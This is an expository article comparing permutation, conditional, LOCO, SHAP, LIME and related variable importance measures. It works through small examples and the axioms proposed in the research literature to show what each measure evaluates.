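# Permutation, conditional, leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME variable importance: what each measure evaluates

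## What an importance number is computed from

Variable importance measures are methods from statistics and machine learning that put a number on how much each input of a predictive model matters. The inputs are called features or variables, interchangeably. A model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will survive might use age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values as features, and an importance measure would give one number for each. Medical researchers now usually publish such models with some account of what drives them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults with sepsis and found some form of explainability analysis in 64. Only 38 reported calibration, the check that predicted risks agree with observed outcomes.

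Analysts use importance numbers for different purposes. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mentions deciding which features need precise measurement, making an opaque model more transparent, and finding when it may fail. These uses all concern the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that analysts often want to learn about the process that generated the data, and study the model as a stand-in for it.

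Permutation importance, conditional importance, LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), SHAP and LIME are all model-agnostic. An analyst can compute them for any kind of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, without access to its internal workings.

### Function, score and label

A fitted model is a function that takes one value for each feature, x = (x1, …, xp), and returns an output f(x). A learning algorithm, or learner, takes a data set and returns such a function. For example, random forest is a learner, and the forest that a hospital fitted to last year's admissions is a fitted model. The same learner would return a different function if the hospital ran it on this year's admissions.

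The function is also distinct from the way a computer stores or evaluates it. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two decision trees, which are flowcharts that test one feature at a time. Both trees output 1 when x1 and x2 both equal 1, and 0 otherwise, but one tests x1 first and the other tests x2 first. They compute the same function because they agree on every possible input. But if x1 is missing and x2 equals 0, the tree that starts with x1 cannot get past its first test, while the tree that starts with x2 outputs 0 without needing x1.

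A classifier usually works in two stages. The function produces a score, often an estimated probability, and a cut-off turns the score into a class label. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, compares the stages to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default cut-off is 0.5, but users can change it. In the guide's insurance example, retuning lowers the cut-off to about 0.02, which changes the labels but leaves the scores the same.

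The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the label changes. With two continuous features, it is typically a curve on a plane. Moving the cut-off can shift the boundary without changing any score. Scores can also change without moving the boundary. Suppose one classifier gives every input on the positive side a score of 0.51, another gives the same inputs 0.99, and both give all other inputs 0.1. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifiers assign the same label to every possible input, which makes them predictively equivalent, but a doctor who reads the scores would treat the patients differently. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as length of stay, instead of a label, so it has no decision boundary.

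### Loss and data

A loss is the penalty for one prediction. Under 0/1 loss, the penalty is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Under squared error, it is the squared difference between the output and the true value. If a patient's true class is 1, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both give the correct label, so the penalty under 0/1 loss is 0 for each. Under squared error, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.01. The choice of loss therefore determines whether differences between scores count when the label stays the same.

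The expected loss, E[L(Y, f(X))], is the average loss over the whole population, where Y is the true outcome, X is the features, L is the loss, and E is the average over the joint distribution of X and Y. Analysts can't observe that distribution directly, so they average over a sample. This average is usually too low on the training data, because the learner chose f to fit those rows. Test data, which the learner didn't use, give a fairer estimate. The choice between training and test data also affects importance. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that features with high importance on the training data but not on held-out data may cause overfitting.

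An importance number also depends on how the features are distributed, even when the function is fixed. The rule in the earlier example outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 both equal 1, so changing x1 alters the output only for people whose x2 equals 1. That could be one person in a hundred in one population and everyone in another.

An importance number also takes its units from the loss or performance measure used to compute it. The scikit-learn guide computes importances under several measures for one regression model fitted to a diabetes data set. The top feature's importance is 0.204 under R² (the share of variance that the model explains) and about 1,014 under squared error. The guide lists only features whose importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Sex meets that threshold under R² and squared error but not under percentage error. An importance of 0.2 is therefore hard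 to interpret unless the analyst states which measure and data were used.

### Taking a feature away

A function of two inputs has no value when one of them is missing, so to measure what a feature contributes, an analyst has to decide what "without the feature" means. Most of the differences between importance measures come from this decision. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods all simulate the removal of features and then record what changes. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some circumstance is present with a case that is otherwise alike but lacks it.

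Three choices pin down a method within this scheme. The analyst chooses how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to compare before and after, and how to boil the comparisons down to one number per feature. When the behaviour is the expected loss and the analyst removes one feature at a time, the recipe takes the form that Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for the R language, describe:

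importance of feature j = E[L(Y, prediction without feature j)] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

A positive value means predictions get worse without the feature. The table lists the choices for the main measures, largely following the classification by Covert and colleagues. It includes SAGE, a method related to SHAP that divides up a model's overall performance rather than a single prediction.

| Measure | What replaces the feature | What the analyst compares | How one number results |
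|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Its own values, shuffled across rows | Loss over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
| Conditional importance | Values redrawn to fit the other features | Loss over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
| LOCO | Nothing; the learner trains a new model without it | Loss over a data set | Remove one feature at a time |
| SAGE | An average over possible values | Loss over a data set | Shapley value |
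| SHAP | An average over possible values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME | Draws from a replacement distribution | One prediction | Coefficient in a fitted linear model |

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages what a feature adds when different sets of the other features are already known.

SHAP and LIME, in their usual form, do not use the true outcome Y. They describe how features affect the model's output, whether or not those effects make the predictions more accurate. Consider a model with a single feature, f(x1) = x1, in a population where Y is independent of X1. Shuffling X1 leaves the expected loss unchanged, so permutation importance is zero. Every prediction still depends entirely on x1, so measures based on predictions, such as SHAP and LIME, will still assign importance to X1.

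The third column of the table also separates global from local measures. A global importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set or population, while a local importance describes one prediction, such as one patient's estimated risk. Analysts often average the absolute size of local SHAP values to get a global ranking. This average is still on the scale of the model's output, not its loss.

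### Two worked examples

The measures are easier to compare in small cases where every quantity is known, because any disagreement must then come from their definitions, not from estimation noise.

Example A uses the rule from the pair of trees and adds a distribution. X1 and X2 are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, so the four possible inputs are equally likely. Y = X1 AND X2, which equals 1 with probability 1/4. The model f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 reproduces Y exactly, so its 0/1 loss and squared error are both zero. Its output is always 0 or 1 and serves as both score and label.

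| x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) | Output if only x1 flips | Output if only x2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two features are interchangeable in both the function and the distribution, so any sensible global measure based on predictions must give them equal importance. Their importance can still differ at a single input. At (1, 0), flipping x2 changes the output, but flipping x1 does not. At (0, 0), flipping either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but flipping both changes it.

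Example B is a regression problem. The features X1 and X2 are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The outcome is Y = X1 + ε, where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of both features. The model is f(x) = x1, so its predictions don't depend on x2. Its expected squared error is σ², the lowest that any function of the two features can achieve. The value of σ² can be left unspecified because it cancels when one expected squared error is subtracted from another.

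The examples differ in redundancy, meaning that one feature carries information which another feature also carries. Example A has no redundancy. Knowing that X2 landed on 1 doesn't help to guess X1, so once the analyst removes X1, the remaining data can't help to reconstruct it. Example A does contain an interaction, since the effect of each coin depends on the other. Interaction and redundancy are different properties, and an example in Ewald and colleagues shows that they can differ widely. If Y equals 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins shows 1, either coin alone is useless for predicting Y, but the pair determines it. In Example A, a single coin is partly informative, because Y must be 0 when X1 = 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X1 = 1.

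In Example B the features are correlated, with X2 = 0.6 · X1 + 0.8 · Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of X1. If X2 equals 2, the best guess for X1 is about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, down from 1. Because Y follows X1, the best guess for Y is also 1.2. X2 therefore helps to predict Y on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known. Ewald and colleagues describe this pattern as an unconditional association without a conditional one.

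Redundancy can make useful features look useless when they are removed one at a time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that when two perfectly correlated features both predict the outcome well, retraining the model without one of them does not reduce its performance, because the other carries the same information. Redundancy also means that some ways of replacing a feature's values produce unrealistic combinations. In Example B, pairs of values near (2, −2) are about 1,800 times rarer than pairs near (2, 2), but shuffling one column independently would make them equally common. In Example A, shuffling produces only the four combinations that already occur, in their usual proportions.

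### A number from the tree itself

Gini importance, a common measure for decision trees and forests, adds up the reduction in impurity (for classification, the mixing of classes) at every split on a feature, weighting each split by the share of the data that reaches it. Scornet (2020) explains this calculation for impurity measures generally in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*. Gini importance depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions, so the trees that test the coins of Example A in opposite orders receive different Gini values even though they compute the same function. McTavish and colleagues contrast this with permutation importance, conditional model reliance, LOCO, SHAP and LIME, which they say "evaluate only the decision boundary".

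### The object of the measurement

Example B shows that "importance" can mean more than one thing. X2 is irrelevant to the function f, but it is relevant to anyone in the population who wants to predict Y and cannot observe X1. The example doesn't settle whether changing X2 in the world would change Y, because a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with X2 causing X1 and with X1 causing X2. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat these as separate scientific questions, each with its own definition of what it means for a feature not to matter, and they advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same definition. Burk and colleagues sort the possible targets of an importance analysis into a fitted model, the learner that produced it, and the relationship between features and outcome in the population. Interpreting an importance number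 therefore requires knowing which of these it describes.

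## Deciding what the importance should describe

People who ask about a feature's importance usually have a decision to make. That decision determines whether the importance should describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the population.

An auditor needs facts about one fitted model. Some US courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and one concern is that the predictions draw on race or sex. A defendant scored by one such program, COMPAS, wants to know how much the model that produced the score depends on race, not how a retrained version would behave. The developer keeps the model secret, but Fisher and colleagues concluded from available scores that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors.

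A hospital manager deciding whether to keep paying for a laboratory test needs information about the learning algorithm. If the hospital drops the test, its analysts will train a new model, which can use other features to make up for the missing one. The new model may predict just as well, even if the current one relies heavily on the test. Comparing the two models measures what Fisher and colleagues call "algorithm reliance".

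A medical researcher who wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease needs facts about the population. Ewald and colleagues distinguish three types of association, where X−j stands for all features except Xj:

- **Unconditional association:** Xj helps to predict Y on its own.
- **Association given all other features:** Xj still helps to predict Y when X−j is known. A doctor would ask about this to find out whether measuring a biomarker is strictly necessary.
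- **Association given a chosen set of features:** Xj still helps when only that set is known. A doctor would ask about this to find out whether a few other biomarkers could replace it.

Ewald and colleagues point out that a single importance score can reveal at most one of these types. For X2 in Example B, a score for unconditional association should be positive, while a score for association given all other features should be zero.

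Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, treat causal importance separately. It concerns how an outcome would have changed if a feature had been different, for example if a person had been five years younger.

### Losses or predictions, one case or many

The analyst also has to choose between comparing losses and comparing predictions. The hospital manager should compare losses, because the test is worth its price only if it makes predictions more accurate. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination may prefer to compare predictions, since a protected attribute can change applicants' scores without making them more accurate. Raskutti and colleagues connect importance to fairness in this way. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute and doesn't involve the true outcome.

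The choice matters less when the model is the best possible one. Let m(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the average outcome at x, which is the best prediction under squared error, and let m−j be the best prediction without feature j. Then:

E[(Y − m−j)²] − E[(Y − m)²] = E[(m − m−j)²]

The left side, which compares losses, equals the right side, which compares only predictions, because the errors Y − m(X) average to zero at every x, so the cross term vanishes. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, conclude from this that the usual division between the two kinds of measure is artificial.

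The equality can fail for other models, such as the earlier f(x1) = x1 in a population where Y is unrelated to X1. If X1 has variance 1 and both X1 and Y have mean 0, replacing the model's output with 0 produces a mean squared change of 1 in the predictions but lowers the loss by 1.

A patient who asks why her own risk is high needs a local importance, and the hospital manager needs a global one. Raskutti and colleagues define three ways in which a function can ignore a feature: everywhere, in a neighbourhood of one input, or at a single point, meaning that the derivative with respect to that feature is zero there. A function that ignores a feature everywhere also ignores it locally, but the reverse need not hold. For example, a decision tree's output is constant around almost every input, so very small changes to a patient's values usually have no effect, but a larger change that crosses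 a split may alter the prediction.

### Information that two features share

When features are correlated, the analyst also has to choose how to treat the information they share. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use house prices as an example. The number of rooms and the surface area are correlated and may carry some of the same information about price, while the neighbourhood may add information that neither contains. An analyst who wants to measure unique contributions may want to lower the importance of rooms and area to account for their overlap, but this may be undesirable if the goal is to find useful predictors, because both features can predict price well.

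In Example B, the best prediction of Y without any features is 0, and its expected squared error is 1 + σ². Knowing only X1 reduces this error by 1, to σ². Knowing only X2 reduces it by 0.36, because the best prediction is then 0.6 · X2. Knowing both features is no better than knowing X1 alone, so 0.36 of the reduction is shared by the two features and the remaining 0.64 comes only from X1.

| Treatment of shared information | X1 | X2 | Sum |
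|---|---|---|---|
| Counts for both (each feature used alone) | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Split (average over both orders of adding the features) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Counts for neither (each feature added last) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call these marginal, Shapley and conditional importance. They recommend marginal importance for screening features or judging whether a cheap measurement is useful on its own, conditional importance for deciding whether to acquire one more measurement, and Shapley importance for dividing credit among correlated measurements that capture the same thing.

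Interactions complicate this. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, Y = Z · W + ε, where Z and W are independent standard Gaussian variables, and a third feature, Q, is a noisy proxy for Z. No feature reduces the error alone, so all three marginal importances are zero. If Q's correlation with Z is 0.6, the conditional importances are 0.64 for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. They add up to 1.64, although all three features together reduce the error by only 1. Conditional importance adds each feature last, so it leaves out shared information but counts an interaction in full for each feature that the interaction needs. The Shapley importances are 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06, which add up to 1. Q receives some credit because it reduces the error when W is known but Z is not.

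Verdinelli and Wasserman consider perfect redundancy, where Y depends on X1 and the other features are exact copies of it. Conditional importance is then zero for every feature. With ten identical features, Shapley importance gives each one a tenth of the credit. They find both results misleading and would rather say that the importance of X1 cannot be estimated from such data.

### Rival requirements

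Some researchers approach the choice through axioms, which are requirements that an importance measure must meet. Write ψ(j) for the importance of feature j in the population. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose one axiom:

- **Minimal axiom:** ψ(j) = 0 if and only if Xj is independent of Y given X−j.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three, as an alternative to the axioms behind the Shapley value:

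- **Functional dependence:** ψ(j) = 0 if and only if m(x) is not a function of xj.
- **Correlation-free:** ψ(j) may depend on the distribution of Y given X, on the distribution of Xj and on the distribution of X−j, but not on how Xj and X−j vary together.
- **Linear agreement:** if m(x) = β1x1 + … + βpxp, then ψ(j) = βj².

In Example B, m(x) = x1, so linear agreement requires an importance of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The minimal axiom and functional dependence also require 0 for X2. Marginal importance is 0.36 for X2 and Shapley importance is 0.18, so both measures violate all three requirements.

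Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with two Gaussian features whose correlation was 0.6. The outcome depended on only one of them, but SAGE gave both positive importance. They warn that such results could lead scientists to false discoveries. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen answer this kind of objection by arguing that giving a proxy a share of the credit is not an error. Both positions are reasonable, since a positive Shapley importance is poor evidence that a feature adds anything to the others, but Shapley importance was not designed to test that.

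Conditional importance gives 0.64 and 0, which satisfies the minimal axiom and functional dependence but not linear agreement. It isn't correlation-free either. If the correlation rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and Y still equalled X1 + ε, the importance of X1 would fall to 0.19. In a linear model, conditional importance equals βj² times the variance of Xj that the other features don't explain. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore divide by that variance, which restores the value of 1 in Example B. Correlation can still affect the corrected measure when the model is nonlinear.

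To remove the effect of correlation completely, Verdinelli and Wasserman define a measure for an imaginary population in which Xj is independent of the other features but Y depends on the features as before. In the house-price case, that population would include ten-room houses with 30 square metres of floor space. Real data contain few or no such houses, so the estimate would rely on extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler correction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues question whether importance should be corrected for correlation, because an analyst interested in unique contributions wants correlation to affect the result.

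Linear agreement also makes importance depend on units. Measuring area in square feet instead of square metres divides its coefficient by about 10.8 and the squared coefficient by about 116. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming standardised features when they use squared coefficients as importances.

### When the mean hides an association

The minimal axiom and functional dependence agree in Example B, but they can conflict. If Xj is independent of Y given the other features, it can't affect the mean of Y given those features, so m does not depend on Xj. The converse holds only under an additional assumption, because Xj could change the distribution of Y without changing its mean.

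Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two conditions coincide in two common settings. The first is regression with Y = m(X) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of X, so the features can affect Y only through m(X). The second is binary classification where the probability of class 1 is a one-to-one function of m(X), as in logistic regression. That probability determines the whole distribution of a binary outcome, so here too the features can affect Y only through m(X).

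A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows why the noise assumption matters. In the version that Reyero Lobo and colleagues use, X1 and X2 are independent and Y ~ N(X1, X2), so Y has mean X1 and variance X2, which must be positive. Since m(x) = x1, functional dependence and linear agreement require X2 to have zero importance. But X2 changes how likely different outcomes are. When X1 = 0, the probability that Y exceeds 3 is about 0.1% if X2 = 1 and about 16% if X2 = 9. The minimal axiom therefore requires X2 to have nonzero importance, so no measure can satisfy it together with the other two requirements here.

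The loss determines whether a measure can detect this association. Under squared error, the best prediction is X1 whether or not X2 is known, so X2 has zero importance. Ewald and colleagues show that a conditional importance of zero implies conditional independence if the model is the best possible one and the loss is cross-entropy, which evaluates predicted probabilities. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that a predictive model can't capture effects on variance alone, so no stronger notion of importance is available. Their argument holds for models that predict only an average, but a model that predicts a full distribution could capture these effects, which would be useful to a hospital that plans its beds around unusually long stays.

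A similar problem arises in classification under 0/1 loss, which is the same for any two scores that give the same label. Removing a feature may then leave accuracy unchanged, even though the feature is associated with the outcome.

### Is the model the object or a stand-in?

Researchers disagree about whether measures that retrain the model describe something different from measures that keep it fixed. In *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar argues that retraining shifts the interpretation from a single model to the learner. The chapter uses LOFO as another name for LOCO.

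Molnar's example is a random forest that predicts bike rentals, with temperature as its most important feature. When he added an exact copy of the temperature column and trained a new forest, both columns had a LOCO importance of almost zero. The new forest still relies on temperature, but each column makes the other redundant. Molnar therefore considers LOCO unsuitable for auditing a model, but useful for studying the learner or the underlying phenomenon.

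Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that retraining changes how an analyst computes the number, but argue that models are stand-ins for the process that generated the data, and that most measures ultimately estimate some property of the population. Their main evidence is that, for the best model under squared error, LOCO equals half of the conditional importance computed by redrawing a feature. This shared value is the total Sobol' index, the average variance of m(X) that remains when X−j is known. In Example B, training without X1 raises the loss by 0.64. Redrawing X1 given X2 raises it by 1.28, because the original and redrawn values vary independently around the same centre, each with variance 0.64.

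This result applies to the ideal function m, and a fitted model may differ from m in ways that affect importance. Ewald and colleagues simulated data with two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. Their linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in test data, but it included the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. The two parts almost cancelled until one feature was shuffled, which raised the loss. The model's dependence on these features matters to an auditor, but it would mislead a researcher studying the population.

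Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect such dependence to fade as the training sample grows, because the best model does not use features that add nothing. In their main simulation, with ten features and 5,000 samples, the measures that satisfy the minimal axiom gave an unimportant feature almost no importance.

Molnar's own research also uses models as stand-ins. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) treat permutation importance as a statistical estimator to relate it to the process that generated the data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen offer a way to reconcile the two views by splitting the gap between population importance and its estimate into two parts. Model error is the difference between importance in the population and importance in the fitted models. Estimation error comes from measuring the fitted models' importance on a limited sample. A researcher studying the population needs both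 errors to be small, while someone auditing the fitted model needs only a small estimation error.

What the importance should describe also affects how analysts should retrain the model. Molnar notes that keeping the learner's settings fixed takes less computation than retuning them for each reduced set of features, and keeps the new models closer to the original. Retuning gives better information about how the features relate to the outcome.

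## Shuffling one feature: permutation importance

Permutation importance keeps the fitted model as it is and scrambles one column of the data. If the predictions get worse, the model was using that column to predict the outcome. An analyst needs only the model, a data set with known outcomes and a loss, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the data.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature across the rows, leaving the outcome and all other features in place.
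3. Compute the model's average loss on the altered rows.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, or divide the second by the first.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

Shuffling a feature's values doesn't change their distribution, but it breaks the feature's link with the outcome, as intended. It also breaks the feature's link with the other features, which causes most of the method's problems.

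### From random forests to any model

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proposed the method for forests of decision trees that vote on a class. The learner grows each tree on a random sample of the rows, so the rows left out of that sample, called the tree's out-of-bag rows, can serve as its test data. Breiman shuffled a feature within each tree's out-of-bag rows, ran those rows down the tree and saved the votes. He then compared the majority vote for each row with its true class. The importance was the percentage increase in the error rate. One run of 1,000 trees gave an importance for every feature without a separate test set.

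In one of his examples, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that vote had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

In a second example, on diabetes, shuffling ranked feature 2 first, feature 8 second and feature 6 third. A forest that used only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all the features. Adding feature 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two useful features are identical, a forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by about the same amount, but neither improves the predictions once the forest has the other.

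Fisher and colleagues turned the procedure into a definition that applies to any model. They shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of the inputs to each tree. Imagine drawing two people, a and b, independently from the population. The model predicts b's outcome from b's features, except that feature j comes from a. The average loss over such pairs is the switched loss:

e_switch(f) = E[L(Y(b), f(Xj(a), X−j(b)))]

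Fisher and colleagues divide this by the ordinary expected loss, e_orig(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], and call the ratio model reliance. A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. In their definition, Xj can also be a group of features that move from a to b together.

### Estimating the switched loss

With a sample of n rows, the most thorough estimate uses every pair of different rows. Row i supplies feature j, and row k supplies the outcome and the other features:

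ê_switch(f) = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σi Σk≠i L(yk, f(xi,j, xk,−j))

The sum leaves out pairs in which i equals k because they are the original, unshuffled rows. They make up one in every n pairs, so including them would pull the estimate towards the original loss, to an average of (1 − 1/n) · e_switch + (1/n) · e_orig. An ordinary random shuffle has the same bias because it leaves one row in its old place on average. The bias is negligible with 1,000 rows but is a tenth of the importance with ten.

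The all-pairs estimate needs n(n − 1) predictions per feature, or 999,000 for 1,000 rows. Fisher and colleagues therefore also give a version that needs only about n predictions. It splits the sample into two halves, pairs their rows in order, and swaps feature j within each pair. Both estimates of the switched loss are unbiased when the analyst fixes the model in advance. Both are also U-statistics, a well-studied class of averages over groups of observations, so by standard theory they are approximately normal in large samples. For linear models under squared error, algebra simplifies the all-pairs calculation so that its computing time grows only in proportion to n.

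### The two examples

In Example A, the model x1 · x2 reproduces the outcome exactly, so its original loss is 0. Shuffling x1 changes its value half of the time, and this changes the output only when x2 equals 1, which also happens half of the time. The two events are independent, so 0/1 loss rises by 0.25, which is the importance of X1. By symmetry, the importance of X2 is also 0.25. Squared error gives the same values because every output is 0 or 1.

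In Example B, the model is f(x) = x1 and the outcome is Y = X1 + ε. Write X1′ for the shuffled feature, which is independent of both X1 and ε. The squared error after shuffling is:

E[(X1 + ε − X1′)²] = 1 + σ² + 1 = 2 + σ²

The original squared error was σ², so the importance of X1 is 2. The importance of X2 is 0 because the model does not use it. Neither value depends on the correlation of 0.6.

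Half of the increase of 2 comes from losing the information in X1, since the best prediction without any features has an error of 1 + σ², which is only 1 above the model's original error. The other half arises because the model's predictions still vary with the shuffled values. Permutation importance therefore measures how much misleading values of a feature increase the error of a model that still uses it, which can exceed the increase from losing the feature's information.

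A positive importance also doesn't show that the feature is associated with the outcome on its own. In the earlier case where Y equals 1 when exactly one of two coins shows 1, shuffling either coin raises the 0/1 loss of a perfect model by 0.5, although neither coin alone helps predict Y. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero importance does imply such an association if the feature is independent of the other features given Y.

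### Linear models

For a linear model f(x) = β1x1 + … + βpxp under squared error, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for model reliance. Written as a difference for feature j, it becomes:

e_switch − e_orig = 2βj · [Cov(Y, Xj) − Σk≠j βk Cov(Xk, Xj)]

The bracket is the covariance between Xj and the part of Y that remains after subtracting the other features' contributions to the prediction. If the coefficients are the best possible ones, the bracket equals βj · Var(Xj), and the formula shrinks to:

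e_switch − e_orig = 2βj² · Var(Xj)

For X1 in Example B, this gives 2 · 1² · 1 = 2. Correlation between features affects the result only if it changes the coefficients. The result extends to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, because shuffling a feature's values is the same as shuffling the heights of its curve at those values.

The first formula can also give a negative importance. Suppose the model in Example B were f(x) = −x1, which has the wrong sign. The squared error would be 4 + σ² before shuffling and 2 + σ² after it, so the importance would be −2 and the model reliance would be below 1. Shuffling reduces the error because this model predicts worse from the true value of x1 than from a random one. Fisher and colleagues point out that such models are usually suboptimal. Here, always predicting 0 would give an error of only 1 + σ².

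The factor of 2 matters when comparing measures. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a perfect predictor under squared error, permutation importance is twice Verdinelli and Wasserman's correlation-free measure. They defined that measure for an imaginary population with independent features, and shuffling creates a sample from that population.

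### Ratio or difference

In Example A, the difference is 0.25, but the ratio is undefined because the original loss is 0. For a nearly perfect model, the ratio is huge and unstable because it divides by a tiny loss. Fisher and colleagues prove guarantees for both measures, but only those for the ratio require the original loss to stay above some positive value.

The ratio also changes with the noise in the outcome. In Example B, the ratio for X1 is 1 + 2/σ², which is 3 if σ² = 1 and 21 if σ² = 0.1, even though the model uses X1 in the same way and the difference is 2 in both cases. But the ratio has the advantage of having no units. If a hospital measured length of stay in hours instead of days, the difference under squared error would grow by a factor of 576, while the ratio would stay the same. Breiman's percentage increase is the ratio in another form, since a tripled error rate is a ratio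 of 3 and an increase of 200%. The ratio and the difference rank the features of one model on one data set in the same order, because every feature has the same original loss.

### How many shuffles

Two random shuffles of the same column give slightly different importances. Averaging over B independent shuffles divides the variance due to shuffling by B, so halving the standard error due to shuffling takes four times as many shuffles.

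More shuffles don't remove the error from having a limited sample of rows. Suppose σ² = 1 in Example B and the test set has 100 rows. The importance of X1 then varies from shuffle to shuffle with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Averaging ten shuffles reduces this to 0.09. But the choice of the 100 rows contributes a standard deviation of about 0.35, which would remain even after averaging over every possible shuffle. Error bars that reflect only repeated shuffling are therefore too narrow for conclusions about a wider population.

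### Training or test data

Breiman evaluated each tree on rows that weren't used to train it. Fisher and colleagues argue that held-out rows aren't strictly necessary. They prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for all models in a class at once, including the one fitted to the same data. The bound is useful only if the class is simple enough for the sample size, so it helps little with a very flexible model fitted to a few hundred rows.

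According to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with an application to insurance, permutation importance on training data shows how much the model relies on a feature to make its predictions, while on test data it shows how much the feature contributes to performance on new cases. Suppose a model has memorised its training rows using a column of random numbers. Shuffling that column in the training data ruins an almost perfect fit, so the column looks important. Shuffling it in the test data has little effect, because the column never helped there and the model's predictions were already guesses.

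Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, goes further and argues that training data are enough, because overfitting is irrelevant to how much a fixed model relies on a feature. This is reasonable for his measure, which records how much the predictions change and does not use the outcome. It is less convincing for a measure that compares losses, because the model was fitted to the outcomes in the training rows and its loss on those rows already reflects that.

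### A single permutation

Dorador proposes replacing repeated random shuffles with one fixed permutation. He objects, among other things, that random shuffling makes importances depend on the seed, which he considers a problem for auditors and regulators, that repeated shuffles take extra computation, and that some shuffles barely move the values. His method sorts the feature's values and moves each one half-way along the ranking, wrapping round at the end. With six rows, the lowest value swaps with the fourth lowest, the second with the fifth, and the third with the sixth. Dorador proves that no permutation has a larger minimum displacement when displacement is measured around a circle of ranks. Reversing the order would move the extreme values further but would barely move the middle ones.

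A faster variant skips the sorting and shifts the column by half the number of rows. When the number of rows is even, this pairs the same rows as the split-half estimate of Fisher and colleagues.

Dorador tested both variants in 192 simulated scenarios with 50 repetitions each. The scenarios had 100 to 10,000 rows, 10 or 100 features, low or high noise, and correlations of at most 0.3. The models were linear or logistic regressions, so their coefficients could serve as the "true" importances. The table shows the average correlation between estimated and true importances across the 48 scenarios in each row.

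| Task and outcome | Rank shift | Row shift | One random shuffle | Ten random shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| Classification, linear | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Classification, nonlinear | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.863 | 0.879 |

The rank shift took about 25 milliseconds in the regression scenarios, compared with 98 for ten random shuffles. In classification, it took 27 milliseconds, compared with more than 180. Accuracy improved most with few rows, many features or noisy outcomes.

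These results don't show that the choice of permutation caused the improvement, because the methods also differed in what they measured. Dorador's variants averaged the squared change in the predictions, while the random shuffles used the rise in loss, with negative values set to zero. The simulated rows were in random order, so shifting a column by half its length is about as good as one random shuffle. Yet the row shift clearly beat the average of ten shuffles. The scoring is the more likely cause, because the change in a linear model's predictions depends only on the coefficients and the feature's values, while the change in loss also contains noise from the outcome.

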